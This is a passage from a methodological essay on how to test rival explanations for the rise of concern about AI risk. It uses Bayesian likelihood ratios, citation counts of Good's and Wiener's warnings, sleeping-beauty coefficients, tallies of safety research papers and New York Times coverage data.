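| A letter in which an official asks a long-standing member of the community to draft the institute's remit | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Given the letter, a government policy paper that cites none of the community's work | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |

After the letter, the odds are

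1/2 × 6 = 3

or 3 to 1 in favour of the community. After the policy paper they are

3 × 1/3 = 1

so the historian should now regard the two accounts as equally likely. Someone who published only the letter would have made a good case for Haas, and someone who published only the policy paper would have made a good case against.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit used for loudness, because people find it easier to judge large differences that way. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The letter weighs about 8 decibels and the policy paper about −5. The method comes from I. J. Good, who thought one decibel was about the smallest difference in belief that people could judge reliably. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive.

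In Fairfield and Charman's own case study, how strongly the same evidence favoured one explanation depended on the rival it was compared with. Chile abolished a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005, after the president publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to show that it cared about inequality. Government insiders said that the opposition had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged that this testimony favoured the president's appeal by 30 decibels over the explanation that Chile's political institutions encouraged compromise, because the institutions had not changed. It favoured the appeal by only 3 decibels, a ratio of about 2 to 1, over the explanation that wealthy Chileans had less to lose from the reform by 2005.

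Similarly, the failure of Bill Joy's warning in 2000 counts strongly against the idea that a famous advocate is enough, but it barely distinguishes the capability account from the community account, because AI systems were weak then and the community had scarcely formed.

### Counting one newspaper story twice

A historian with many clues will want to multiply all their likelihood ratios together. This is correct only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already used. For a newspaper story *S* and a later jump in citations *J*, the probability of finding both if an account *H* is true is

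P(S and J | H) = P(S | H) × P(J | S, H)

where the last term is the probability of the jump *given that the story appeared*. Replacing it with the plain probability of the jump counts part of the story's weight twice.

Suppose a newspaper runs a long story about Good's 1965 paper, and citations to the paper jump the next year. In this invented case, the story had a 40% chance of appearing if the community was needed, because members brief journalists, and a 10% chance if capability was enough, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Under either account, citations have an 80% chance of jumping if the story appears, because academics read newspapers, and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

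The careless method asks how likely the jump was overall. If the community was needed, the answer is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

and if capability was enough, it is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

The ratio is about 2.2, so the historian multiplies 4 by 2.2 and gets nearly 9. But once we know about the story, the jump was equally likely under both accounts, so its ratio is 1 and the combined ratio is still 4. With prior odds of 1/2, the mistake raises the probability of the community account from 67% to 82%.

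The mistake grows quickly as more journals are counted. If citations jumped in ten journals, each with these same chances, and the historian counted every jump separately, the combined ratio would exceed 12,000. That is more than decisive by Fairfield and Charman's standard, even though all of it would rest on one newspaper story.

The same problem arises in the real record. Bareis and colleagues note that von der Leyen's speech of September 2023 repeated the words of that May's extinction statement, so the two don't count as independent judgements, one by researchers and one by a government, that the danger was serious. The speech is still evidence of recognition, since von der Leyen could have ignored the statement. It is poor evidence, though, of whose warning she had accepted. Kayser-Bril attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit published it and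 many academics also signed it. The speech therefore fits both the interest account and the community account.

Using different kinds of source doesn't guarantee that the evidence is independent. Fairfield and Charman imagine a researcher who hears a story from an informant in December and then finds it in a newspaper from the previous May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read the article, so finding it adds less evidence than it seems to. How much less depends on which explanation we assume. If companies had planned the warnings, for example, one press office might be behind an interview, an article and a speech that would otherwise look unconnected.

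### Objections to the method

The obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses, which Fairfield and Charman largely concede. No procedure turns a letter into a likelihood ratio, and giving a range instead of a single figure still means guessing its limits. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, goes further, arguing that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply with a much more favourable view of what it can do for qualitative research.

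I think Zaks is right to worry about precise-looking answers. Five clues that each favour an account by 3 to 1 together favour it by 243 to 1, and a historian can easily find five such clues by searching longer for evidence on one side than on the other. The method is also laborious. Fairfield and Charman's analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

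The numbers still help locate a disagreement. A critic of the invented British example might argue that ministries routinely ask outsiders to draft remits, so the letter had a 15% chance of existing even if capability was enough. The letter's likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and the final odds from 1 to 1/3. The dispute would then be about how ministries behave, which somebody could investigate by looking up who drafted the remits of other new bodies. Historians can also publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds.

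A harder problem to manage is that Bayes' rule compares only the explanations somebody has thought of. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on AI safety policy in the United States and China, Kalish (2025) argues that great-power competition limited the influence of safety experts. That suggests a rival explanation missing from the table, in which a government founds an institute mainly to avoid falling behind other states. Such a government might well ask an expert to draft the remit (say, a chance of 30%) and then write its policy paper in its own terms (say, 60%).

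If the two original accounts start out equally likely, the letter and the policy paper together leave the community account at 67% and the capability account at 33%. If the new rival is added and all three start out equally likely, the figures become 22% for the community account, 11% for the capability account and 67% for competition between states. The community account is still twice as likely as the capability account, but both are now probably wrong. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to start again whenever a new rival appears. This is sound advice, but nobody can apply it to a rival they haven't thought of. The percentages are therefore much less trustworthy than the ratios between named accounts.

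Some people also object that history happened only once, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability of what happened. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly the available information supports a claim, so it doesn't require repeated trials. A detective can reasonably call one suspect more likely than another even though the murder happened only once.

The objection does count against the likelihoods. A historian who says that a letter had a 5% chance of existing needs some idea of how ministries usually behave, and this has to come from other cases. Other countries provide less evidence than their number suggests, because governments watch each other. Britain and the United States launched their institutes in the same year, and treating those decisions as independent would be rash.

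### Comparisons already published

No published study seems to have tested all five accounts against each other for AI risk. Perry and Uuk advised campaigners rather than explaining the past. Campos and Schiff do not try to separate the causes they name. Bareis and colleagues examined the assumptions behind predictions of uncontrollable AI, not why people came to accept those predictions. Cheung's 2025 study of British policy shows that the government responded to a perceived crisis, a response that multiple streams, epistemic communities and the capability account all predict.

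Kalish's thesis comes closest to setting rival explanations against each other. It compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, weighing Haas's theory of epistemic communities against an explanation based on great-power rivalry. Kalish finds that the AI safety community had many of the features of an epistemic community but no lasting influence in either country. American officials were receptive under President Biden but later turned towards deregulation and competition. Chinese policy put ideological conformity and national security first, even though experts had a place in official institutions.

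But Kalish asks why the experts' influence did not last, not why governments began to pay attention. Someone could use the American half of the story to study the second question by comparing the dates of the experts' contacts with officials to the dates of the main advances in AI.

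## Counting citations to the early warnings and to later work

The rival accounts predict different citation patterns. Citations are useful evidence because they are public and dated, but they are easy to misread. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship instead, partly because they considered citation data noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers received a work.

### Getting a fair yearly count

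A historian studying Good's and Wiener's papers needs a comparison group, because later readers singled those papers out. For Good's 1965 paper, which appeared in the book series *Advances in Computers*, the other chapters in the same volume are a natural choice because they are the same age and had much the same readers. If several of those chapters were also forgotten for decades and then rediscovered, the revival of Good's paper probably needs no explanation specific to AI risk. For Wiener's paper, the comparison group could be articles from the same month of *Science*.

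OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and Scopus, a subscription database, both list the works that cite a given text, and both have gaps. Scopus holds few reference lists from before 1970, so it misses most of the first decade of reactions to Wiener. A database may also list one paper as two works if citations give it different dates, and the historian then has to merge the entries. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, dates Good's paper to 1966, while *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) dates it to 1965. Wiener also repeated his warning in books, which some authors will have cited instead of the article.

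Raw citation counts rise even when interest doesn't, because more papers appear every year. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* puts the growth of scientific output at 3–4% a year. At that rate, output increases four- to sevenfold in fifty years, so a paper with 2 citations in 1965 and 10 in 2015 may only have kept pace with that growth.

AI research has grown much faster than that. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted the papers accepted at ten leading conferences, and the total rose from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. If a constant share of these papers had cited an early warning, its yearly citations from them would have nearly tripled in five years. The historian should therefore divide citation counts by the number of papers in the citing field, using AI papers for citations by AI researchers and philosophy papers for citations by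 philosophers.

### Reading what each citation is for

Most sections of Good's 1965 paper are about memory, meaning and cell assemblies, which the psychologist Donald Hebb theorised were groups of brain cells that work together. Good modified Hebb's theory into a "subassembly theory" to explain how a brain physically stores and recalls meaning. If a psychologist cites the paper for this theory, a database counts that citation the same way as one about the control of machines.

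Someone therefore has to read every citing passage. Five labels would cover most cases: the author accepts the danger, rejects it, mentions the intelligence explosion without the danger, lists the paper as history, or cites it for an unrelated point. Two people should label the passages separately and without seeing the dates, because a coder who expects a change after 2014 will tend to find one.

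*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) shows why citations need to be read in context. It quotes Good's passage on the intelligence explosion as far as the last invention that people need ever make, but omits his proviso about control. It praises Good's style, suggests that the passage might inspire "AI Doom" threads online, and then returns "Back to Earth" to discuss how performance on research challenges will improve. A keyword search would find Good's name next to "doom" and count the paper as expressing worry, although a reader would label the passage as sceptical.

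*TASRA* accepts the danger, and credits Wiener with seeing how hard it is to give a machine a purpose that matches what people want, and Good with seeing that self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. But these citations appear in a short history near the start of a work on AI risk, and its authors had obviously taken up the subject already. The citations are good evidence that AI risk had been recognised by 2023, but they do very little to show that Good or Wiener helped to cause that recognition.

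After the reading, a more useful measure is

D(t) = citations in year *t* that discuss the danger ÷ all AI papers in year *t*

Suppose (the figures are invented) that Good's paper had 5 citations in 1990, 1 of them about the danger, when there were 5,000 AI papers. In 2020 it had 100 citations, 20 of them about the danger, and there were 100,000 AI papers. Citations rose twentyfold, but *D* is 2 per 10,000 AI papers in both years.

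### Measuring a long sleep

A paper that gets very few citations for years and then a great many is called a sleeping beauty. Older studies set thresholds for how few citations counted as sleep and how many as waking, and found such papers to be rare. One of these studies, reviewed in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, put them at 1.3 in every 10,000.

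Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a coefficient, *B*, that anyone can calculate for any paper. Let *c*(t) be the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and let *m* be the year in which citations peak. Draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year:

ℓ(t) = c(0) + t × (c(m) − c(0)) ÷ m

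The coefficient adds up how far the real count falls below this line, with each year's gap divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none:

B = sum from t = 0 to m of (ℓ(t) − c(t)) ÷ max(1, c(t))

The division makes citations during the quiet years count heavily against a paper. The invented series 1, 0, 0, 0, 3, 11 shows how the sum works.

| Year after publication | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap ÷ max(1, citations) |
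|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 17. Ke and colleagues define the awakening as the year when the count is furthest from the line, which here is year 3. That was the last silent year, so a search for the cause of an awakening should also cover the year or two after it.

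Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22,379,244 papers in the sciences and social sciences, published over more than a century. The top 1% of scores starts at about 33, so a score of 17 falls outside it. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on adsorption (how substances stick to surfaces), whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete scored 2,258, and its citations began to rise sharply in 1994.

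Ke and colleagues found no natural break between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, only fewer papers at each higher score. Even the stricter rate of 1.3 per 10,000 would give about 2,900 sleeping beauties among 22 million papers. Nearly all of them would have had nothing to do with AI risk, and a policy window would be an odd explanation for the revival of a formula for measuring particles with X-rays. A late rise in citations to Good or Wiener is therefore not, on its own, evidence for the theories of multiple streams or epistemic communities.

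A late rise in citations still needs a cause. When Ke and colleagues randomly shuffled citations among physics papers, while ensuring that papers cited only earlier ones, no paper scored above 30, whereas real papers scored in the thousands. *Delayed Recognition* lists proposed causes, including too much to read, conflict with existing theory, the author's low standing, conservative institutions and too little promotion of the idea. Most of these are ordinary features of academic life. But the last is very close to the lack of a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's multiple streams framework, so a defender of that framework could say it already covers one of the general causes.

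### Problems with using *B* here

The coefficient does not adjust for the growth of the literature. If a field doubles every year and a paper always gets the same share of its citations, the counts might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Interest in the paper has not changed, yet *B* is about 7, with an awakening in year 3. Dividing the counts by the field's growth first gives a flat series and a *B* of zero. But division also produces fractions, so the effect of the 1 in max(1, c(t)) depends on whether the historian counts citations per thousand papers or per million. It is simpler to leave the counts unadjusted and compare Good's *B* with those of the other chapters in the volume.

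The calculated year of awakening can also change while citations are still rising. If the invented series gains one more year with 31 citations, *B* rises from 17 to about 40 and the awakening shifts from year 3 to year 4, even though the earlier counts are unchanged. Ke and colleagues estimate that citations to nearly 90% of papers have already dropped sharply from their peak, so those papers' scores are mostly settled. Papers about AI risk may well be in the other 10%. Anyone using the awakening year to test whether Bostrom's book or ChatGPT revived interest in Good should repeat the calculation with the data cut off at different years, such as 2015, 2020 and 2025.

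*SciSciNet*, an open collection of data about research, already gives *B* and the awakening year for 52,699,363 journal articles with at least one citation. It uses only citations between journal papers. Wiener's article qualifies, but Good's chapter in a book series may not. Even Wiener's score would leave out a large part of the reaction that matters most here, because AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

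### What is known about Good and Wiener

Nobody seems to have published yearly citation counts for either paper with a label on each citation. Individual citations are easier to find, and they suggest that the two papers had rather different citation histories.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960, within months of its appearance. Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, which is the objection Wiener had complained about. Few people were better placed to appreciate Wiener's point, but Samuel rejected it. A raw citation count does not distinguish this rejection from an endorsement.

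In 1981 an author writing about computers and society cited Wiener for the view that computers, because of their size and speed, are more than tools and in some sense create a new reality. This worry is vaguer than the fear of losing control. *TASRA* cites the 1960 article for the mismatch between a machine's purpose and its makers' wishes. Three citations can't establish a trend, but if these are typical, authors never stopped citing Wiener and gradually changed what they cited him for. Wiener's *B* might then be low because of the early citations, even though recognition of the danger came late.

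One early mention of Good's 1965 paper came from Good himself. The abstract of his 1970 paper refers to a previously published argument that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within a few decades, and stresses both the machine's promise and its dangers. A coder should count self-citations separately, because they show that the author still believed the argument, not that anyone else had noticed it. Lukasiewicz's echo of the 1965 paper's opening in 1974 and Vinge's quotation of its forecast in 1993 are better evidence that other people read it. Both focused more on the machine's arrival than on Good's condition about keeping it under control.

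Good proposed an association in his 1970 paper. Just before *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) came out, a commenter on an online forum wrote that the article would be the first to cite the 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligent machines. The commenter added that the paper had been briefly famous because Good let slip details in it about his secret wartime work with Turing.

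The claim is plausible, but one counterexample would refute it, and it does not seem to rest on a systematic search. A 1975 citation found in a database would not be enough to do so, because the citing author might have been interested in codebreaking machines. To check the claim, someone would have to collect all the works before 2012 that cite the paper, including books and conference papers, and read the citing passages. Even if the claim is true, it is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because people could have discussed superintelligent machines widely and cited Good's better-known 1965 paper instead. But the 1970 paper's proposal for an association does not appear in the 1965 abstract or in the much-quoted passage on the intelligence explosion. If nobody cited the 1970 paper for that proposal, there is little sign that anyone took it up.

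### Finding out who woke a paper

Ke and colleagues also show how to look for the cause of an awakening, which may be more useful for AI risk than the coefficient. They list the works that later authors cite together with the sleeping paper, and compare the titles of the papers that cite it before and after its awakening.

Their main example is a 1955 article by Eugene Garfield about indexing citations. It received little attention for almost fifty years and became popular around 2000, when authors began to cite it alongside Garfield's later articles on rating journals. A 1977 study of conflict in a small group was taken up by network researchers some thirty years later because an influential paper had used its data as a test case. Researchers from other disciplines often start such revivals. For about 80% of the thousand papers with the highest scores, at least three-quarters of the citations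 came from outside the paper's own discipline.

The accounts differ on which works should appear alongside Good's paper in reference lists. If a community of experts revived it, papers that cited it around its awakening should also have cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other members. If advances in capability revived it, they should have cited technical papers from the previous few years. *Data Science at the Singularity* fits neither pattern very well, because it cites Good by way of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and enthusiast for superhuman machines who credits Good with the idea. Perhaps optimists revived the paper before the people who worried about it did. The reference lists are in OpenAlex, and a student could test these explanations against them in a few weeks.

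The results will probably be somewhat ambiguous, because authors also cite Bostrom to disagree with him and may cite a famous book without having read it. Here, too, someone has to read the passages that contain the citations.

### Counting the whole field

Researchers could have taken up AI risk without citing Good or Wiener, so the number of papers on the subject is a better measure of recognition than citations to two old ones. Several groups have counted such papers, but each counted something different.

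For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 documents, which covered dangers of every kind. The yearly number rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. If it had grown only as fast as science in general, it would have reached about 16. Some of the extra growth may come from the database, because the search covered full texts where OpenAlex had them, and recent papers are more often freely available.

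Jehn and colleagues then sorted the documents into groups that cite similar works. AI was the largest subject, with climate change a close second. The groups' proportions have stayed fairly similar since 2010, apart from some shifts such as a burst of work on pandemics in 2020. This counts slightly against the capability account. AI was the danger that was visibly growing more powerful after 2012, so its share should have risen. A community interested in catastrophes in general, and growing in every subject, would produce roughly this pattern. The data end too early to show much about the years after ChatGPT, when AI's share may well have risen.

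The search terms favour the community account. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković made "global catastrophic risk" prominent. Good and Wiener used neither term, and an AI researcher who used different words to write about losing control of machines would not appear in the count. Papers on AI found with these terms can therefore be expected to share many references with the field's founding texts, and Jehn and colleagues found that this overlap was among the largest between any two groups. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than the field's other key works, but those citations come from critics as well as followers.

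Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords up to June 2025, and kept the 608 most cited results. One dates from 1995 and none from the next fifteen years. There were 2 in 2016, 10 in 2017, 38 in 2020 and 198 in 2024, and 81.58% of the 608 came from 2021 or later. Keeping only highly cited papers favours older ones, which have had longer to be cited, so the true rise was probably steeper.

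The phrase "AI safety" is missing from the count between 1996 and 2010 because authors had not yet settled on it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both writing about the danger by then. A likely reason the phrase spread is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set out five practical research problems. In Kingdon's terms, this was a workable solution that a doctoral student could start on, and more papers followed. But the paper also put the phrase in front of thousands of researchers, some of whom must have begun using it for work they would have done anyway. A count of the phrase can't separate these two effects, but a historian could check whether researchers who adopted it were already working on those problems under other labels before 2016.

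Azmi and colleagues also don't report how many AI papers were published each year. Without those totals, the rise from 38 to 198 is compatible with every account, including the null account.

### The two per cent that looks steady

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, provides a denominator. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published a year earlier, estimated about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, also 2% of AI research.

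The two figures would be close even if the share had climbed steeply within each period, because each is a six-year average and the periods have five years in common. Their similarity therefore does little to support the null account, which predicts a constant share.

Safety's share of AI research very probably rose between 2017 and 2022. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, safety research grew by 315% over that period, while computer vision grew by 121% and language processing by 104%. ETO reported a single figure for safety's average share over the whole period, 2%. If AI research as a whole grew by about 110%, and both it and safety research grew at steady rates, then safety's share probably doubled, from about 1.3% in 2017 to about 2.6% in 2022.

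Newer data give a similar result. In its August 2026 update, which covers 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, and part of the increase from 2% may come from changes ETO made to its underlying data between releases.

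The table gives what a level or a rising share would mean for each account, if the papers really were about AI risk.

| Account | If the share stayed level | If the share rose |
|---|---|---|
| Null | It fits | It fails |
| Capability | Better systems drew people to AI but not especially to its dangers | The rise should follow striking advances |
| Interest | Warnings brought in no extra research | The rise should come with new grants or papers from companies |
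| Multiple streams | No window opened for researchers, or nobody used it | The rise should be sudden, with workable research problems already in circulation |
| Epistemic community | The community only kept pace with the field | The rise should start with members' papers and spread to outsiders |

A level share would not strictly refute the last four accounts, because defenders of each could explain it away. But it would be nearly as damaging, because it would leave no change among researchers for them to explain.

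### What counts as safety

Whether the null account fails depends on the condition stated before that table. Most of ETO's papers are not about AI risk. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects, which includes work on bias, explainability and resistance to noisy data. Semafor reported that the researchers deliberately chose a broad definition instead of covering only existential risks.

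The definition also ordinarily leaves out research agendas, and papers that address public policy or mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. By these rules, Good's and Wiener's warnings would probably not count as safety research, and neither would much of what Bostrom wrote. In Kingdon's terms, ETO mostly counts solutions and leaves out attempts to persuade people that there is a problem. A historian who used this definition to measure recognition of AI risk would miss almost all of its early history.

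A broad count can hide a large change in a small part of it. Suppose that safety in ETO's sense really had stayed at 2% of AI research, while papers on loss of control went from 1% of safety research to 10%. Their share of all AI research would have risen tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, but the published figure would have stayed the same. The total could just as easily rise because of a boom in papers on biased hiring software, even if nobody wrote about loss of control.

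The growth by country suggests that ETO's count largely follows the expansion of AI research in general. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew by 1,481% in India and 365% in China, but by only 119% in Britain and 66% in the United States. The organised groups that worry about AI risk are mostly American and British. If they had driven the growth, we would expect it to be faster in those two countries.

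Silva defined safety more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences using their titles and abstracts. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290) and overtook ethics. The total number of accepted papers grew less than threefold over the same period.

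Different denominators explain much of why the narrower definition gives the larger share. ETO counts every English-language AI article, including 200,000 on medicine, while Silva counts papers at leading conferences, where new subjects catch on early. The steep rise at these conferences is very hard to reconcile with the null account. Silva attributes the dominance of safety to political and monetary influence, which would support a version of the interest account, but a count of papers can't show why researchers wrote them.

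A separate count, which also used a language model, provides the yearly figures needed to apply the threshold of 1% for three years in a row. It covers every paper accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the largest machine-learning conferences. Safety's share was 0.3% in 2019, just under 1% in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. It reached 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The threshold was therefore met in 2025, the third year in a row above 1%. A threshold of 0.1% would have been met by 2021 at the latest, and one of 5% can't be met before 2027.

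Those dates still use "safety" as a stand-in for AI risk. Of the 2,328 safety papers in that count, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 about alignment training, but only 34 were about scheming and deception and 9 about keeping control of an untrustworthy system. If only the last two groups count, their share over the whole period is about 0.08%, below even the lowest threshold. I think counting only those two is too strict, because many people study interpretability to catch a machine that is deceiving them, though others do it to fix faults in a product. The historian would have to read the papers to find out which, as with citations to Good.

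In the same count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. This resembles the pattern in the table's last row, where members start and outsiders follow, although nine papers are a weak baseline. It also counts against the idea that specialist funders paid for most of the recent growth. But the capability account can explain the newcomers too, since large language models gave ordinary researchers something new and fascinating to study. The newcomers' reference lists should help to decide between the two explanations.

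## Counting newspaper coverage

Few ministers or voters read conference papers, so anyone who heard about AI risk before 2023 probably heard about it from the press. Newspapers also provide dated articles over a much longer period than the conference counts cover. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the main historical series, based on every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all.

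### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, rated each paragraph on how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was loss of control, with the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, as examples.

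Fast and Horvitz counted an article as being about AI if the workers rated at least one of its paragraphs as related to AI, and as expressing a concern if at least one paragraph did. They divided the number of AI articles each year by the number of all articles the newspaper published that year, and the number of articles expressing each concern by the number of AI articles.

AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell after the AI industry's slump in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Even so, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in the last years of the series as in the 1980s.

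If the tripling is real, the null account fails for this newspaper, because that account requires the share to stay the same. The finding also shows that overall tone is a poor measure of recognition. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises one study that found most AI news from 1956 to 2018 positive and another that found a growing critical tone in four publications. Both findings can be right, but neither shows whether the critics were writing about privacy or about machines escaping control.

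If visible capability was enough to raise fears of losing control, Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 should have raised them, and the series offers some evidence on whether it did. Fast and Horvitz list subject tags that were unusually common on AI articles in each period. "Chess" and "computer games" appear for 1995–99, while "doomsday" appears only for 2010–15. This suggests that the Times mostly treated the match as a story about chess, but the lists are samples, and a tag could qualify by appearing on only two AI articles. The yearly loss-of-control figures for 1997 and 1998 would be a better test, if those years had enough articles to count.

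### How much 231 mentions can support

The yearly counts are probably too small to establish the tripling reliably. The researchers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, and the quiet years must have had fewer. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. A year with two such articles is compatible with an underlying rate of anything from about 0.2 to 7 a year. The baseline for the tripling is also short, since the "1980s" in this series covers only 1986 to 1989.

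Because the mentions were sparse, Fast and Horvitz accepted a concern if at least one of the three workers marked it. They tested this rule by reading paragraphs themselves, but only for a different concern, the military use of AI. With one vote required, 81% of the marked paragraphs discussed military uses, a proportion known as precision. Requiring two votes raised precision to 100% but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The 41% is a slight underestimate, because they looked for genuine cases only among paragraphs that at least one worker had marked.

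The 81% may not carry over to loss of control. A killer drone is easy to recognise, whereas a joke about robot overlords might or might not count as a fear of losing control. Suppose that each worker wrongly ticked the box for 1 paragraph in 200. The expected number of paragraphs with at least one false mark would be

8,000 × (1 − 0.995³) ≈ 119

or about half of the 231.

False marks spread evenly over the years would not produce a rising trend, but longer articles could. At the same error rate per paragraph, an article with one paragraph about AI has a 1.5% chance of a false mark, and an article with four has a 5.8% chance. If journalists moved from passing mentions of AI to whole features about it, the share of articles falsely marked as worried could nearly quadruple even if worry stayed the same. Longer articles also have more room for genuine mentions of any topic.

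Fast and Horvitz's other results count against this explanation. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly became less common over the same years, and so did the hope that AI would make work easier. Longer articles should have made both more common. The tripling therefore probably reflects a real change, although the exact size of that change is doubtful.

The researchers also looked for the trend outside the newspaper. They trained a program on the workers' labels to recognise fear of losing control, then ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence on Reddit, an online discussion site. The trend was similar, and about 80% of the program's positive labels were right in a sample of 100 posts. This is evidence that the fear wasn't confined to one newspaper's editors. But people on Reddit discuss newspaper stories, so the two series may partly reflect the same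 stories.

Somebody could settle much of this by reading the 231 mentions, which would take a day or two, and noting whether each journalist shares the fear, reports somebody else's or makes fun of it. The published series combines all three. A recount requiring two votes would also be worthwhile, because if the share still triples, the weak voting rule did not create the trend.

### Before newspapers said "AI"

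The series has almost no data for the decades after Turing's talk. The Times supplies full text only from 1986, so Fast and Horvitz collected the abstracts of its articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 mention AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mention robots. Fast and Horvitz rightly judged these too few to extend their analysis.

Those 40 abstracts do not prove that newspapers ignored the early warnings, because an abstract leaves out most of an article and the search used a term that journalists had hardly adopted. "Artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, four years after Turing's broadcast. Newspapers of the period wrote about "electronic brains", "giant brains" and "thinking machines". A 1960 article with one of these terms in its headline could have reported Wiener's warning in full and still be missing from the count.

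Searching for old words also returns irrelevant articles. An "electronic brain" was often just a computer, such as the one CBS used to forecast the 1952 presidential election. In the abstracts from the 1950s, "robot" mostly refers to weapons, including a guided missile described as "the almost human robot of the skies". A search for robots and danger in that decade would return many articles about the Cold War.

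To compare decades, a historian needs two figures for each search: its precision, and its recall, which is the proportion of relevant articles that it finds. Then

relevant articles ≈ articles found × precision ÷ recall

In a hypothetical example, a search finds 20 articles from the 1950s. Half of them are relevant, but the search catches only a tenth of all relevant articles, so the estimated total is 20 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 100. The same search finds 1,000 articles from the 2010s, with precision and recall both at 80%, so the estimate is 1,000. The raw count rises fiftyfold, but estimated coverage rises only tenfold.

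Recall is harder to measure, because it depends on articles the search missed. The subject is so rare that reading random issues from cover to cover might turn up nothing in a month. The newspaper's printed annual index is a better place to start, because its compilers grouped articles by subject as well as by the words in the headline. The historian can read everything under headings such as computers and automation, write down what journalists called the machines, and search again with those words.

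Google Books has a popular tool that charts how often a phrase appears in scanned books, as a share of all phrases of the same length printed that year. Its reach is tempting, since it covers more than two centuries, but it is badly suited to this subject:

- It counts a book once, whether a million people read it or nobody did.
- It leaves out any phrase that occurs in fewer than 40 books, which may exclude just the wording that a few early authors used.
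- Scholarly and scientific books make up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century, so a technical term can become more frequent without becoming more familiar to the public.
- Scanning software misreads letters, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. A capital I looks much like a small l, so "AI" and the first name "Al" are easily confused.

Newspaper searches involve the same sort of ambiguity. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) matched "AI" only in capitals, to avoid the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai", and left out "LLM" because it can mean a law degree as well as a large language model. Even a perfect word match doesn't show the writer's attitude. If "thinking machine" became less common after 1960, people may have lost interest in the idea or started calling it something else.

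### What came first in 2009

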